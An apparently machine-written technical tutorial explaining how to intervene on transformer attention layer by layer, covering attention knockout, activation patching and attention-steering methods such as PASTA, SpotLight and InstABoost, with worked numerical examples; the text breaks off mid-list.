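# Intervening on transformer attention layer by layer

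## How attention works and where it can be changed

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and a mechanism called attention updates those numbers with information from earlier tokens. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can alter these numbers during a run, without retraining the model. For instance, they can raise the attention that an instruction in the prompt receives, or add a vector that makes refusals more likely. Some people do this to control a model's behaviour, and others to find out which parts of the network produce it. In both cases, the result depends heavily on where in the network they make the edit.

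### Layers and the residual stream

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It then passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. A layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the vector it received. For the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

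$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Nothing overwrites it: whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do cancel earlier additions. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into scores over the vocabulary.

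The MLP works on each position separately, and attention is the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to trace where factual information moves.

The model normalises the stream before either block uses it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Models such as Llama 2 use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Both methods remove the vector's overall length, so the block receives only its direction. Adding a vector of length 5 is therefore a large edit to a stream of length 10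 but a very small one to a stream of length 500.

### What one head computes

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 in each of its 16 layers. Each head multiplies the normalised stream by three learned matrices to get three much shorter vectors per token: a query (what this position looks for), a key (what the token offers for matching) and a value (what the head copies if it reads the token). "Looks for" and "reads" are shorthand for arithmetic. The attention score between position $i$ and an earlier or equal position $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$:

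$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 for each query:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}$$

The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix, which brings the result back to the size of the residual stream:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

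The sums stop at $i$ because a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

The last two formulas split a head into two parts. The QK circuit, made up of the queries and keys, determines where the head reads. The OV circuit, made up of the values and the output matrix, determines what the head writes from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs and no normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. A full-size model loses that linearity, but each head still splits into the same two circuits because the split is plain algebra. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that anyone can plot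 an attention pattern, while the value vectors are dense lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. This is probably part of why it is tempting to treat the plot as a full explanation of the head.

Terminology varies between papers. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses "attention scores" for the numbers after the softmax, called weights above, while other authors call the numbers before it "logits". Someone comparing two methods has to check whether each one makes its change before or after the softmax.

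### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose one query has scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three tokens A, B and C. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Now add 5 to all three scores. Every exponential grows by the same factor, $e^5$, and so does their sum, which leaves the weights exactly where they were. The ratio of two weights depends only on the gap between their scores:

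$$\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_B} = e^{s_A - s_B}$$

An edit that lifts every token's score by the same amount, however large, does nothing to that head. Only differences between tokens count.

If C alone gets an extra point, the scores become 2, 1, 1 and the weights 0.576, 0.212, 0.212. C has more than doubled its share, and A and B have each lost about 13% of theirs, because the weights must still sum to 1. In general, adding $\delta$ to the score of a token with weight $\alpha$ gives it the new weight

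$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha e^{\delta}}{1 - \alpha + \alpha e^{\delta}}$$

The same formula holds for a group of tokens that all receive $\delta$, with $\alpha$ as the group's total weight. A token that already has most of the weight has little left to gain. Setting A's score to minus infinity removes it entirely, but the head still produces output because A's weight is redistributed to B and C, which rise to 0.731 and 0.269.

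### The places to intervene

| Place of the edit | What changes directly | What stays the same in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or weights of one head, for one query | Where that head reads from that position | The values available for copying; all other heads |
| Query of one head, at one position | That position's scores against all the tokens it can read | All keys and values; the reading done from other positions |
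| Key of one head, at one token | The score this token gets from its own and every later position | The token's value |
| Value of one head, at one token | What its own and later positions copy from this token | All scores and weights |
| Residual stream, at one position | Queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at that position, in every later layer | Everything at earlier positions |

Changing attention scores and changing attention weights are closely related, because multiplying a weight by $c$ and renormalising is the same as adding $\ln c$ to its score. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, add a constant to the scores of chosen tokens, while Zhang and colleagues scale down the weights of all the other tokens in selected heads and then renormalise. Both methods let the experimenter choose exactly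 which tokens gain attention, but neither can make a head copy something that its OV circuit does not extract from those tokens.

Editing a query gives less precise control over attention than editing the scores directly. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that a query edit adds a single term to each token's score, and that this term depends on the token's key. If two tokens have the same key in a head, no change to the query can give them different scores, but editing the scores directly can. Edits to keys and values can affect several heads at once, because many recent models share one set of keys and values among several query heads. Llama-3.2-1B has 8 such sets for its 32 query heads, so editing one key changes the scores in four heads.

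An edit to the residual stream has the widest reach. Elhage and colleagues explain that something written in an early layer can affect a later head through its queries, keys or values. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it moves. A vector added to the stream can act through all three, and it also affects the MLPs. Normalisation can then shrink the original content. For example, if a model uses RMSNorm and a vector of length 10 is added at right angles to a residual stream vector of length 10, the sum has length 14.1, so rescaling leaves the original content at 71% of its former size. Even if a head's query matrix maps the added vector to zero, its query is only 71% as long as before. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 1.41, 0.71 and 0, and the attention weights would flatten from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.576, 0.284 and 0.140.

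These are all direct effects. Changing even one head's scores can also affect any later layer, because the difference in the head's output enters the residual stream. Unlike an edit to the residual stream itself, this change can affect later layers only through what that head writes.

Activation patching serves mainly as a test. The experimenter replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures how much the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a clean run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying in the other direction shows which are necessary for it.

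Attention knockout stops selected tokens from attending to certain other tokens in selected layers. Geva and colleagues do this by setting the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity in every head of those layers, which makes the attention weights zero.

### Why edits to the prompt last

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing those keys and values, so software computes them once, stores them in the key-value cache, and rereads them at each step.

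Adding a vector to the residual stream at the fifth token of a prompt, after layer 10, changes that token's keys and values from layer 11 upward. The model caches the changed versions, so every token generated afterwards can attend to them, even if the experimenter turns the intervention off once the model has processed the prompt. Heads can also read information many layers after it was written. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how later heads recover information that an earlier layer wrote at another token's position. By contrast, an intervention that starts only with the first generated token leaves the prompt's cached keys and values unchanged and acts only through the new tokens.

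The cache does not store queries, so editing a query at a prompt token directly changes only what the head reads at that token. The edit can affect later tokens only through what the head then writes to the residual stream.

### Why a high weight does not show that the model used the token

Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers have generally judged raw attention weights to be unfaithful explanations of what a model does. The formula for a head's output shows the first reason: each weight multiplies a value vector, which may be tiny. If all the values in the three-token example (after the output matrix) point the same way, with length 0.1 for A and length 1 for B and C, then A receives 66.5% of the attention but supplies about 17% of the output, while B receives 24.5% and supplies 61%. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, states a bound that also applies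 to ordinary transformers. A head's output can never be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of its values, so a head that puts most of its weight on tokens with very short values produces almost no output.

Direction matters as well as length, since values that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine the three factors into one measure of how much token $j$ contributes to the output at position $i$:

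$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value after the output matrix. They tested it by removal. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters they ranked tokens by this measure and by simpler ones, set the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention weights were the poorest guide to which tokens mattered, and including direction brought the largest improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight on its own accounts for 45% of the variance in contribution among tokens after the first, and for only 8% at the first token itself.

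Many heads put a large share of their attention on the first token regardless of its content, and researchers call this token an attention sink. Cunningham and Cirone left sinks out of their main removal test, but when they shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They argue that these values point slightly against those of the other tokens and so cancel the noise that many small weights would otherwise add up to. A token can therefore have a high attention weight and contribute little to a head's output, yet still affect the model's predictions.

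Dangal and Shakya tested whether raising attention weights would change model behaviour. They increased the attention scores of every article, preposition and punctuation mark by up to 2 points, in all heads and layers of four models with at most 3.2 billion parameters. At the strongest setting, attention to those tokens rose by 16–24%, but the models' predictions did not improve overall, and the largest model may have got slightly worse. I would be cautious about relying on this result.

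The Llama models had only two random seeds each. The authors confirmed the shift in attention at a distance of five tokens, but they tested for a benefit, and found none, at 40 to 90 tokens. The shift was also small for a bias of two points, which multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 relative to its unboosted neighbours. Under the formula for $\alpha'$, a rise of only 16–24% would mean that the boosted tokens already held around 80% of the attention, unless changes in other layers worked against the bias. A stronger or better-placed shift might have had an effect.

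## Finding the layers where attention carries the information

Dangal and Shakya raised attention in every head and layer at once, so their result doesn't show whether the same change in a few well-chosen layers would have had a larger effect. Choosing those layers requires knowing where the answer depends on one group of tokens attending to another. Attention knockout can show this without any training, by running the same prompts many times with different connections blocked.

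### The knockout procedure

1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, and record the probability $p$ it gives to the answer (usually to the answer's first token).
2. Choose the reading tokens and the tokens they read. In "Beats Music is owned by", the reading token is the last one, "by", where the model has to predict "Apple". The read tokens could be the subject, "Beats Music".
3. Choose a window of $k$ consecutive layers. In every head of those layers, set the scores between the two groups to minus infinity.
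4. Run the prompts again, record the new probability $p'$, and compute the relative change $(p' - p)/p$.
5. Move the window up and repeat until it has covered the whole network.
6. Repeat the sweep while blocking other connections in the same layers, as a control.

The control is necessary because blocking attention always disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the missing information. It creates activations that never occurred in training, and the softmax shifts the blocked tokens' weight to the remaining ones. If blocking "is owned" in some layers hurt the prediction as much as blocking "Beats Music", the drop would not show that those layers carry information specifically about the subject.

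The first token of the prompt needs its own control. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to it lowers the answer's probability whatever the token is, probably because so many heads use it as an attention sink. Blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 60% when the block could include the first token, and by at most 40% when they always left that token readable. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking the words outside the subject lowered it by about 20% with the first token included and under 5% without it, so most of that apparent effect came from the first token.

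An experimenter can also block attention after the softmax by setting the chosen weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. In the earlier three-token example, if A is removed this way, the weights on B and C stay at 0.245 and 0.090, but the total falls to 0.335 and the head's output usually shrinks. Both methods have side effects, so a result that holds under both is more reliable.

### How facts reach the last token

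Geva and colleagues introduced the procedure to find out how a model recalls facts. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They blocked the last token from reading either the subject or the remaining words, which express the relation ("is owned by"). The block covered a window of 9 layers in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and 5 layers in GPT-J (28 layers).

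Blocking attention to the relation cut the answer's probability by 35–45%, and blocking attention to the subject cut it by up to 60%. The drop from blocking the relation occurred in earlier layers, whether the subject came first in the sentence or later.

Attention carries the subject's information in later layers because earlier layers are still building it up. Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share rose layer by layer to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, cancelling the early MLP outputs at that token lowered the share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. They also fed early versions of the subject's vectors to later attention layers. This reduced the share of prompts in which an attention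 block's output pointed directly to the answer by up to half.

Boosting attention to a subject at too early a layer would make the last token read a vector that does not yet contain the fact. The choice of token also matters. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the subject's final token typically reduced the answer's probability by 50–100%, while blocking attention to all its other tokens usually did not reduce it.

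### How wide to make the window

A window of one layer gives the most precise location, but it can miss an effect if the model picks up the same information in a neighbouring layer. In GPT-2, blocking the relation words in single layers made no significant difference, but blocking them in wider windows caused a clear fall. Information may also have crossed between the two groups of tokens in layers below the window, which is the reason Geva and colleagues give for blocking several layers at a time.

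Wider windows produce larger falls but locate them less precisely. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), which studies models that process sound and video, compared widths of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on a speaker-recognition task. Widths of 1 and 3 gave shallow, noisy falls. At 11, the fall spread over so many layers that it no longer showed where the transfer ended. The study used a width of 7, partly because its two models had 28 and 36 layers, and a window of 9 would have covered almost a third of the smaller one. Widths are easier to compare as shares of the network. Geva and colleagues' windows covered 19% of the layers in GPT-2 and 18% in GPT-J.

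Repeating the map at several widths is a simple check. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), which used a width of 3 by default, did this for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The effect sizes shifted slightly, but the pattern across layers stayed the same.

Another option is to block attention in a range of layers that grows from one end of the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) applied this to trigger tokens that make a 32-layer model change language. Blocking access to the triggers only in the late layers had no effect, so their information had already moved to other tokens by then. Extending the block upward from layer 0 was less informative, because blocking layer 0 alone removed the trigger's effect. Adding layers changed nothing, so this sweep could not reveal layer 17, which the paper identifies as a second critical point.

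### Do the upper layers still need earlier tokens?

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked a broader question: from which layer upward can a model do without the earlier tokens altogether? They used three models with 32 layers each (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) on questions about capital cities, reading comprehension and news summaries, and a mathematical model, Llemma-7B, on sums with single digits. They changed the vectors of all the tokens before the current one in several ways:

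- Noise: replace the vectors at layer $k$ with random ones of the same length, or shuffle their entries.
- Freezing: give every layer above $k$ the vectors from layer $k$, with no further processing.
- Swapping: replace the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt.

In a further test, they skipped the attention blocks above layer $k$ completely.

On the capitals, all three general models kept their normal accuracy when frozen over roughly the top half of the network, and when given noise in roughly the top 30%. When these interventions extended below a certain layer, accuracy dropped almost to chance. The swap had an equally clear boundary, changing the answer from Rome to Paris when made early but having no effect in the top third. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz concluded that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally.

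Freezing is weaker evidence for this than the other tests. The model can still attend to a frozen token, so the result shows only that the token's vector needs no more processing. The results also varied more on the longer tasks. In reading comprehension, where the answer is a passage copied from the text, Llama2-7B matched its normal score when freezing started at layer 20, but Mistral-7B matched its own only when freezing started at layer 30.

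Arithmetic was the main exception. Llemma tolerated freezing in the top half of its layers but noise only in the top 10%, and skipping attention reduced its performance to chance from any starting layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model needs attention throughout its layers.

Later work makes that explanation less likely. *All for One* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B stayed almost fully accurate on sums of the form A+B+C when its last token could read the other tokens in only two layers, near the middle of the network. In all later layers, the last token could attend only to itself and to the marker that begins the text. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also found signs that the numbers reach the last token through attention at a few specific layers. Skipping the attention blocks also stops a token from attending to itself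 and to the first token, and the noise test overwrote the first token too. This may be why Llemma failed, but it would not explain why the other models coped so well with the capitals. The models also differ, so the question remains open.

### Copying a name from the prompt

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task in one model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. For example, a prompt states that Einstein is my friend, then asks for my friend's name. Using 100 names in five prompt templates, they tested in which layers attention to the name is necessary and in which it is sufficient.

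To test whether attention to the name was necessary, they zeroed it after the softmax in windows of 8 layers. Windows in the first half of the network caused few or no failures. In the second half, failures peaked just past the middle of the network and again at the very end. Between these peaks, around layer 24, the same intervention did almost no harm in four of the five templates.

Testing sufficiency is harder, because the last token must be able to read the name only in the window's layers. He and colleagues solved this with three runs, using one-word names and four of the templates. They ran the real prompt up to the start of the window and saved the name's vector. They inserted that vector into a second run, let the last token read it through the window's layers, and saved the last token's vector. They then inserted the last token's vector into a third run, on a control prompt with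 an unrelated token in place of the name, and let the model finish its answer.

At widths of 8, 10 and 12 layers, no window in the first half produced the name. At width 8, success was highest around layer 20, collapsed around layer 24 and partly recovered near the end. At width 12, it was highest near the end, in windows that did not include layer 20. Either the group around layer 20 or a wide enough window at the end can therefore extract the name without the other.

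The early layers still mattered. In these runs, the last token could attend to the name's position only inside the window. For windows of width 10, He and colleagues then let it attend to that position in the other layers too, where the position held only the unrelated control token. They expected the competing token to lower success, but success generally rose, most of all for the deepest windows. The early layers cannot have been supplying the name, because it was not there to read. They do something else at that position that later layers rely on to read the name, and the experiment does not show what.

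This need did not show up in the first test, where blocking any 8 early layers did little harm. It appeared only when He and colleagues cut access in all the layers outside the window. When a stretch of a sliding-window map is flat, blocking any one window in it does little harm, but blocking the whole stretch still might.

Other tokens in the prompt also help the last token get information from the name. When He and colleagues stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, almost half the answers referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates, the model often gave a wrong answer, and the last token attended much less to the name in the late layers. Restoring that attention to its values from before the intervention corrected almost all of these wrong answers.

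### A knockout study with full controls

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) provides the most complete set of controls. It studies Laya, a small encoder with 421 million parameters and 28 layers. Unlike the models above, an encoder generates no text, and its tokens can attend to tokens both before and after them. Laya receives a text, a question and several answer options, each with a name and a description. A marker token in front of each option collects the information the model uses to compute that option's score.

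The authors moved each name onto another option's description and counted how often the model followed the name. A version they had fine-tuned followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions. They then blocked connections in windows of 4 layers, moving the window up 2 layers at a time. Blocking the markers from reading their own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (counted from zero) reduced this to 16.2%. The table gives the results for the 160 questions from two question types that the authors had not used to select components. It also gives the accuracy on all 320 questions with the names in their proper places.

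| What the markers could not read | Layers | Followed the name (%) | Correct with original names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | – | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| Own name | 12–15 | 65.0 | 90.6 |
| Own name | 14–17 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Own name | 16–19 | 18.8 | 90.0 |
| Own name | 18–21 | 57.5 | 90.3 |
| Own description | 14–17 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| The text | 14–17 | 76.2 | 90.3 |
| Other options | 14–17 | 71.9 | 90.3 |
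| The question | 14–17 | 75.0 | 90.9 |

The two windows that work share layers 16 and 17. Blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate on all 320 questions by 41.2 points, about four-fifths of the drop from blocking layers 14 to 17. Most of the reading therefore seems to happen at layer 16, although Khan and colleagues describe it as redundant across several layers. Patching supports this location. Copying the markers' vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names had almost no effect before layer 13, but from layer 16 onward it restored most of the correct option's lead.

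Before running any experiments, the authors predicted that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network. Blocking attention in those layers changed the rate by at most 0.6 points. Nine of their twelve predictions failed, which is a good reason to map the layers instead of guessing.

A knockout tests only the direct connection between tokens, so a null result doesn't show that the information is unused. In one control, blocking the markers from reading the text in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3%, although the questions are about the text. The text's information must therefore reach the decision through other tokens.

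### From layers to heads

A layer map does not show which heads to edit, and attention plots are a poor guide to that too. In Khan and colleagues' model, the attention from markers to names in a window predicted fairly well how much effect blocking that window would have (a rank correlation of 0.73, over only 13 overlapping windows). But across all 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention to the name and the effect of removing the head was 0.01. Removing any single head changed the rate by at most 8.8 points.

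Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, rank heads by their causal effect on whole answers instead of on one next token. They start with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request for prose and the same request for verse, and save the model's answer to each. Then they run the prose prompt, replace one head's output with its value from the verse prompt, and measure which of the two saved answers the model now favours:

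$$\mathrm{IE}(Z) = \log \pi(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}}, Z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}}, Z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the complete answer $r$ after the prompt $p$, and $Z$ is the head's output. They average the score over 50 pairs and select the top few per cent of heads. Computing the scores this way takes a separate run for every head, so they also tested attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a third ranking, they set each head's output to zero. They call this a knockout, although it removes the whole head rather than chosen connections.

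They compared these rankings by steering the selected heads in three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters to produce refusals, reduce flattery or turn prose into verse. A steered answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the intended change, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all models, tasks, steering strengths and steering methods, the success rate was 0.40 for both patching and its approximation. It was 0.34 for heads chosen by linear probes (classifiers trained on the heads' activations), 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for heads ranked by knockout.

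Knockout ranking had a low average overall, but its results varied by steering method. In one method, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added a vector to the selected heads. The vector was the difference between the heads' mean outputs on the two kinds of prompt. With this method, knockout ranking averaged 0.41, compared with 0.32 for random heads and 0.51 for patching. Knockout ranking did worse than random selection when they overwrote the heads' outputs or used a trained edit. Careful ranking may not always be necessary, since steering all heads at once worked equally well in some models and tasks.

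### Why blocking and boosting can disagree

Suppose a token receives 90% of a head's attention. Blocking it removes all of that attention, while adding 2 points to its score raises its weight only to 98.5%. If the token receives 2% instead, blocking it changes almost nothing, but the same 2 points raise its weight to 13%. A knockout map is therefore most sensitive where the head already attends strongly to the token, which may be where a boost can increase attention least. Whether the extra attention in the second case would help depends on what the head copies from the token.

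A small fall is also ambiguous. It might mean that the model hardly uses the blocked information, but later layers can also compensate for a block, or another source of information can outweigh the blocked one. Khan and colleagues found the last of these in a version of Laya trained with randomised names. This version followed the misplaced name on only 11.2% of questions. Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered this to 4.7%, but blocking the descriptions in the same layers instead raised it to 55.9%. The markers were still receiving information from the names, which the descriptions had been outweighing.

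A layer may contribute strongly to a behaviour but offer little control over it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics by measuring what each layer adds directly to the model's output, without using knockouts. In Phi-4-14B, layers 37 and 39 of 40 contributed 1.67 and 1.16, compared with 0.04 and 0.11 for two control layers. Steering at layers 37 and 39 changed only 6 of 145 answers, as the authors had predicted. Experimenters therefore usually choose where to inject a vector by testing that vector at different layers.

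## Changing attention weights directly

A knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero. Attention steering increases the weight on a part of the prompt that the user marks, such as an instruction, while the model runs. The two formulas are short and closely related, but choosing which layers and heads to change is harder, and published results differ on this.

### PASTA

Zhang and colleagues developed PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach), the method that later work usually compares itself with. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every token outside the marked set $H$ by a small factor $r$, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 again:

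$$\alpha'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha_{ij}/C_i & j \in H \\ r\,\alpha_{ij}/C_i & j \notin H \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j \in H} \alpha_{ij} + r \sum_{j \notin H} \alpha_{ij}$$

The default is $r = 0.01$. In the three-token example, marking C shrinks the weights of A and B from 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.00665 and 0.00245. C's weight stays at 0.090, but the total is now about 0.099, so rescaling raises C's weight to about 0.908. Adding $\ln 100$, about 4.6 points, to C's score gives exactly the same result. This boost is much stronger than the maximum of 2 points that Dangal and Shakya added.

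Multiplication keeps the ratio between any two marked tokens' weights the same. Zhang and colleagues chose it for this reason, arguing that adding a large constant would make all the marked tokens' weights nearly equal. Their objection applies only to constants added after the softmax, because adding a constant to the scores before the softmax also preserves the ratios. They also warn against $r = 0$, which would stop the steered heads from attending to the rest of the prompt.

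They tested PASTA on four tasks:

- **JSON formatting:** the model reads a short biography and gives the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. The marked text is the instruction.
- **Pronoun changing:** the model rewrites a biography with "they" in place of "he" and "she". The marked text is again the instruction.
- **BiasBios:** the model picks a person's occupation from 28 options. The marked text is the biography's first sentence, which normally mentions the occupation.
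- **CounterFact:** the prompt gives an old fact and then a new one that contradicts it, for example that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but now plays baseball. The marked text is the new fact.

LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3% on these tasks with plain prompts, 73.5% with three worked examples in the prompt, and 95.5% with PASTA. GPT-J averaged 45.0%, 59.7% and 85.2%, respectively. Putting asterisks around the marked text did not produce the same gains, and in LLaMA-7B it reduced the share of valid JSON from 60% to 19%.

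### How PASTA chooses its heads

Zhang and colleagues select heads by testing what happens when they steer each one:

1. Take about 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks.
2. Steer one head alone and measure the model's score on each task. Repeat for every head.
3. Rank the heads separately for each task.
4. Keep the heads that rank in the top $k$ on every task.

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so profiling it on four tasks takes about 4 million runs. A smaller sample may be enough. Profiling on JSON formatting alone gave 95.0% valid JSON with 200 examples and 95.6% with 1,000.

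For LLaMA-7B, they tried $k$ from 300 to 500, which left 25 to 86 heads. They regard these heads as a profile of the model that carries over to new tasks. When they left the tested task out of the profiling, the averages were still 85.9% for LLaMA-7B and 77.8% for GPT-J, well above plain prompting.

However, the top heads overlap less across tasks than this might suggest. In LLaMA-7B, 53 heads ranked in the top 400 on all four tasks, compared with about 24 expected by chance. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, the overlap was 111 for the top 300 and 153 for the top 350, compared with about 90 and 167 expected by chance. Much of GPT-J's profile may therefore be noise. Choosing heads for a single task avoids this problem but requires a new profile for each task. It raised GPT-J's average from 85.2% to 93.3%, and LLaMA-7B's from 95.5% to 96.6%.

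The heads also transferred unevenly to Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Steering the heads common to all four tasks barely changed Vicuna's rate of valid JSON (66.1%, against 65.4% without steering). Steering heads selected on LLaMA for JSON alone raised the rate to 90.5%, and steering heads selected by profiling Vicuna itself on 200 examples raised it to 98.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their selected heads with simpler choices. On JSON formatting, steering every head in LLaMA-7B gave worse results than not steering at all. When they steered one whole layer or one head, results varied dramatically between layers and between heads of the same layer. Steering the selected heads worked better than all of these. The paper's text gives the number of selected heads but not their layers, so it does not show whether the useful heads cluster at a particular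 depth.

Steering more heads made the models follow the instruction more closely, but past a certain point their answers became less accurate and less fluent. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

### SpotLight and InstABoost: steering every head

Two later methods skip the head search. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a target share of attention, $\psi_{\text{target}}$, for the marked tokens. For each query in each head, SpotLight adds up the weights that the marked tokens already have, $\psi$. If this share is below the target, it adds the same number to all their scores:

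$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \ln\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi} \quad \text{for } j \in H$$

A head that already attends enough to the marked tokens stays as it is. The target is not strictly a minimum, though, because the softmax rescales the weights afterwards. The new share is

$$\psi' = \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1 + \psi_{\text{target}} - \psi}$$

With a target of 0.3, SpotLight raises C's share in the three-token example from 0.090 to only 0.248, because it adds 1.20 points and reaching 0.3 would take 1.47. At the default target of 0.1, the shortfall is negligible because the share always ends up between 0.091 and 0.1.

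InstABoost (Instruction Attention Boosting) is simpler still. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a fixed number $B$ to the scores of all the instruction's tokens, in every head and layer:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + B \quad \text{for } j \in H$$

Adding $B$ to the tokens' attention scores multiplies their weights by $M = e^B$ before rescaling. They tune $M$ between 1 and 20, so $B$ is at most 3. An earlier paper, *Pay Attention to What Matters* by Silva, Ayed and colleagues, also raises the attention scores of instruction tokens. It reports that accuracy on certain instructions rose from 29.4% to 60.4%.

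All three methods add one number to the scores of a group of tokens, but their effects on the same head can differ greatly. The table shows what the formulas give for heads that initially put 0.1%, 9% or 50% of their attention on the marked tokens.

| Share before | PASTA, $r = 0.01$ | SpotLight, target 0.1 | SpotLight, target 0.4 | InstABoost, $M = 19$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
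| 9% | 90.8% | 9.9% | 30.5% | 65.3% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |

InstABoost has little effect on heads that barely attend to the instruction, which is why Guardieiro and colleagues consider head selection unnecessary. SpotLight affects those heads most. With a high target, it makes them put over a quarter of their attention on tokens that would normally get almost none, whatever the heads' usual function.

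Guardieiro and colleagues also offer a theory of why a boost helps. They model a layer as a set of rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the prompt, which compete to update the model's state. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply at some step, a competing rule needs to be stronger by a factor of about

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

to override the instruction. With $M = 10$, the factor is 5.5 for five rules on each side, but only 1.9 for one instruction rule against nine others. The same boost therefore protects an instruction less when more of the prompt competes with it. The theory also predicts that a large enough $B$ will suppress useful context.

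They tested the theory on a small model trained to apply logical rules. As $B$ rose, an adversarial text had to be repeated more times before the model dropped a fact or failed to apply a rule. At $B = 2.5$, accuracy on ordinary inputs had fallen only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This supports the mechanism in an artificial setting, but it doesn't help anyone choose a layer in a full-size model.

### One layer, or all of them?

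Venkateswaran and Contractor ran a layer-by-layer test of direct boosting on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and IBM's Granite 3.1 8B. The test used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They compared four options:

- all heads in one layer;
- one head in one layer;
- the head with the same number in every layer;
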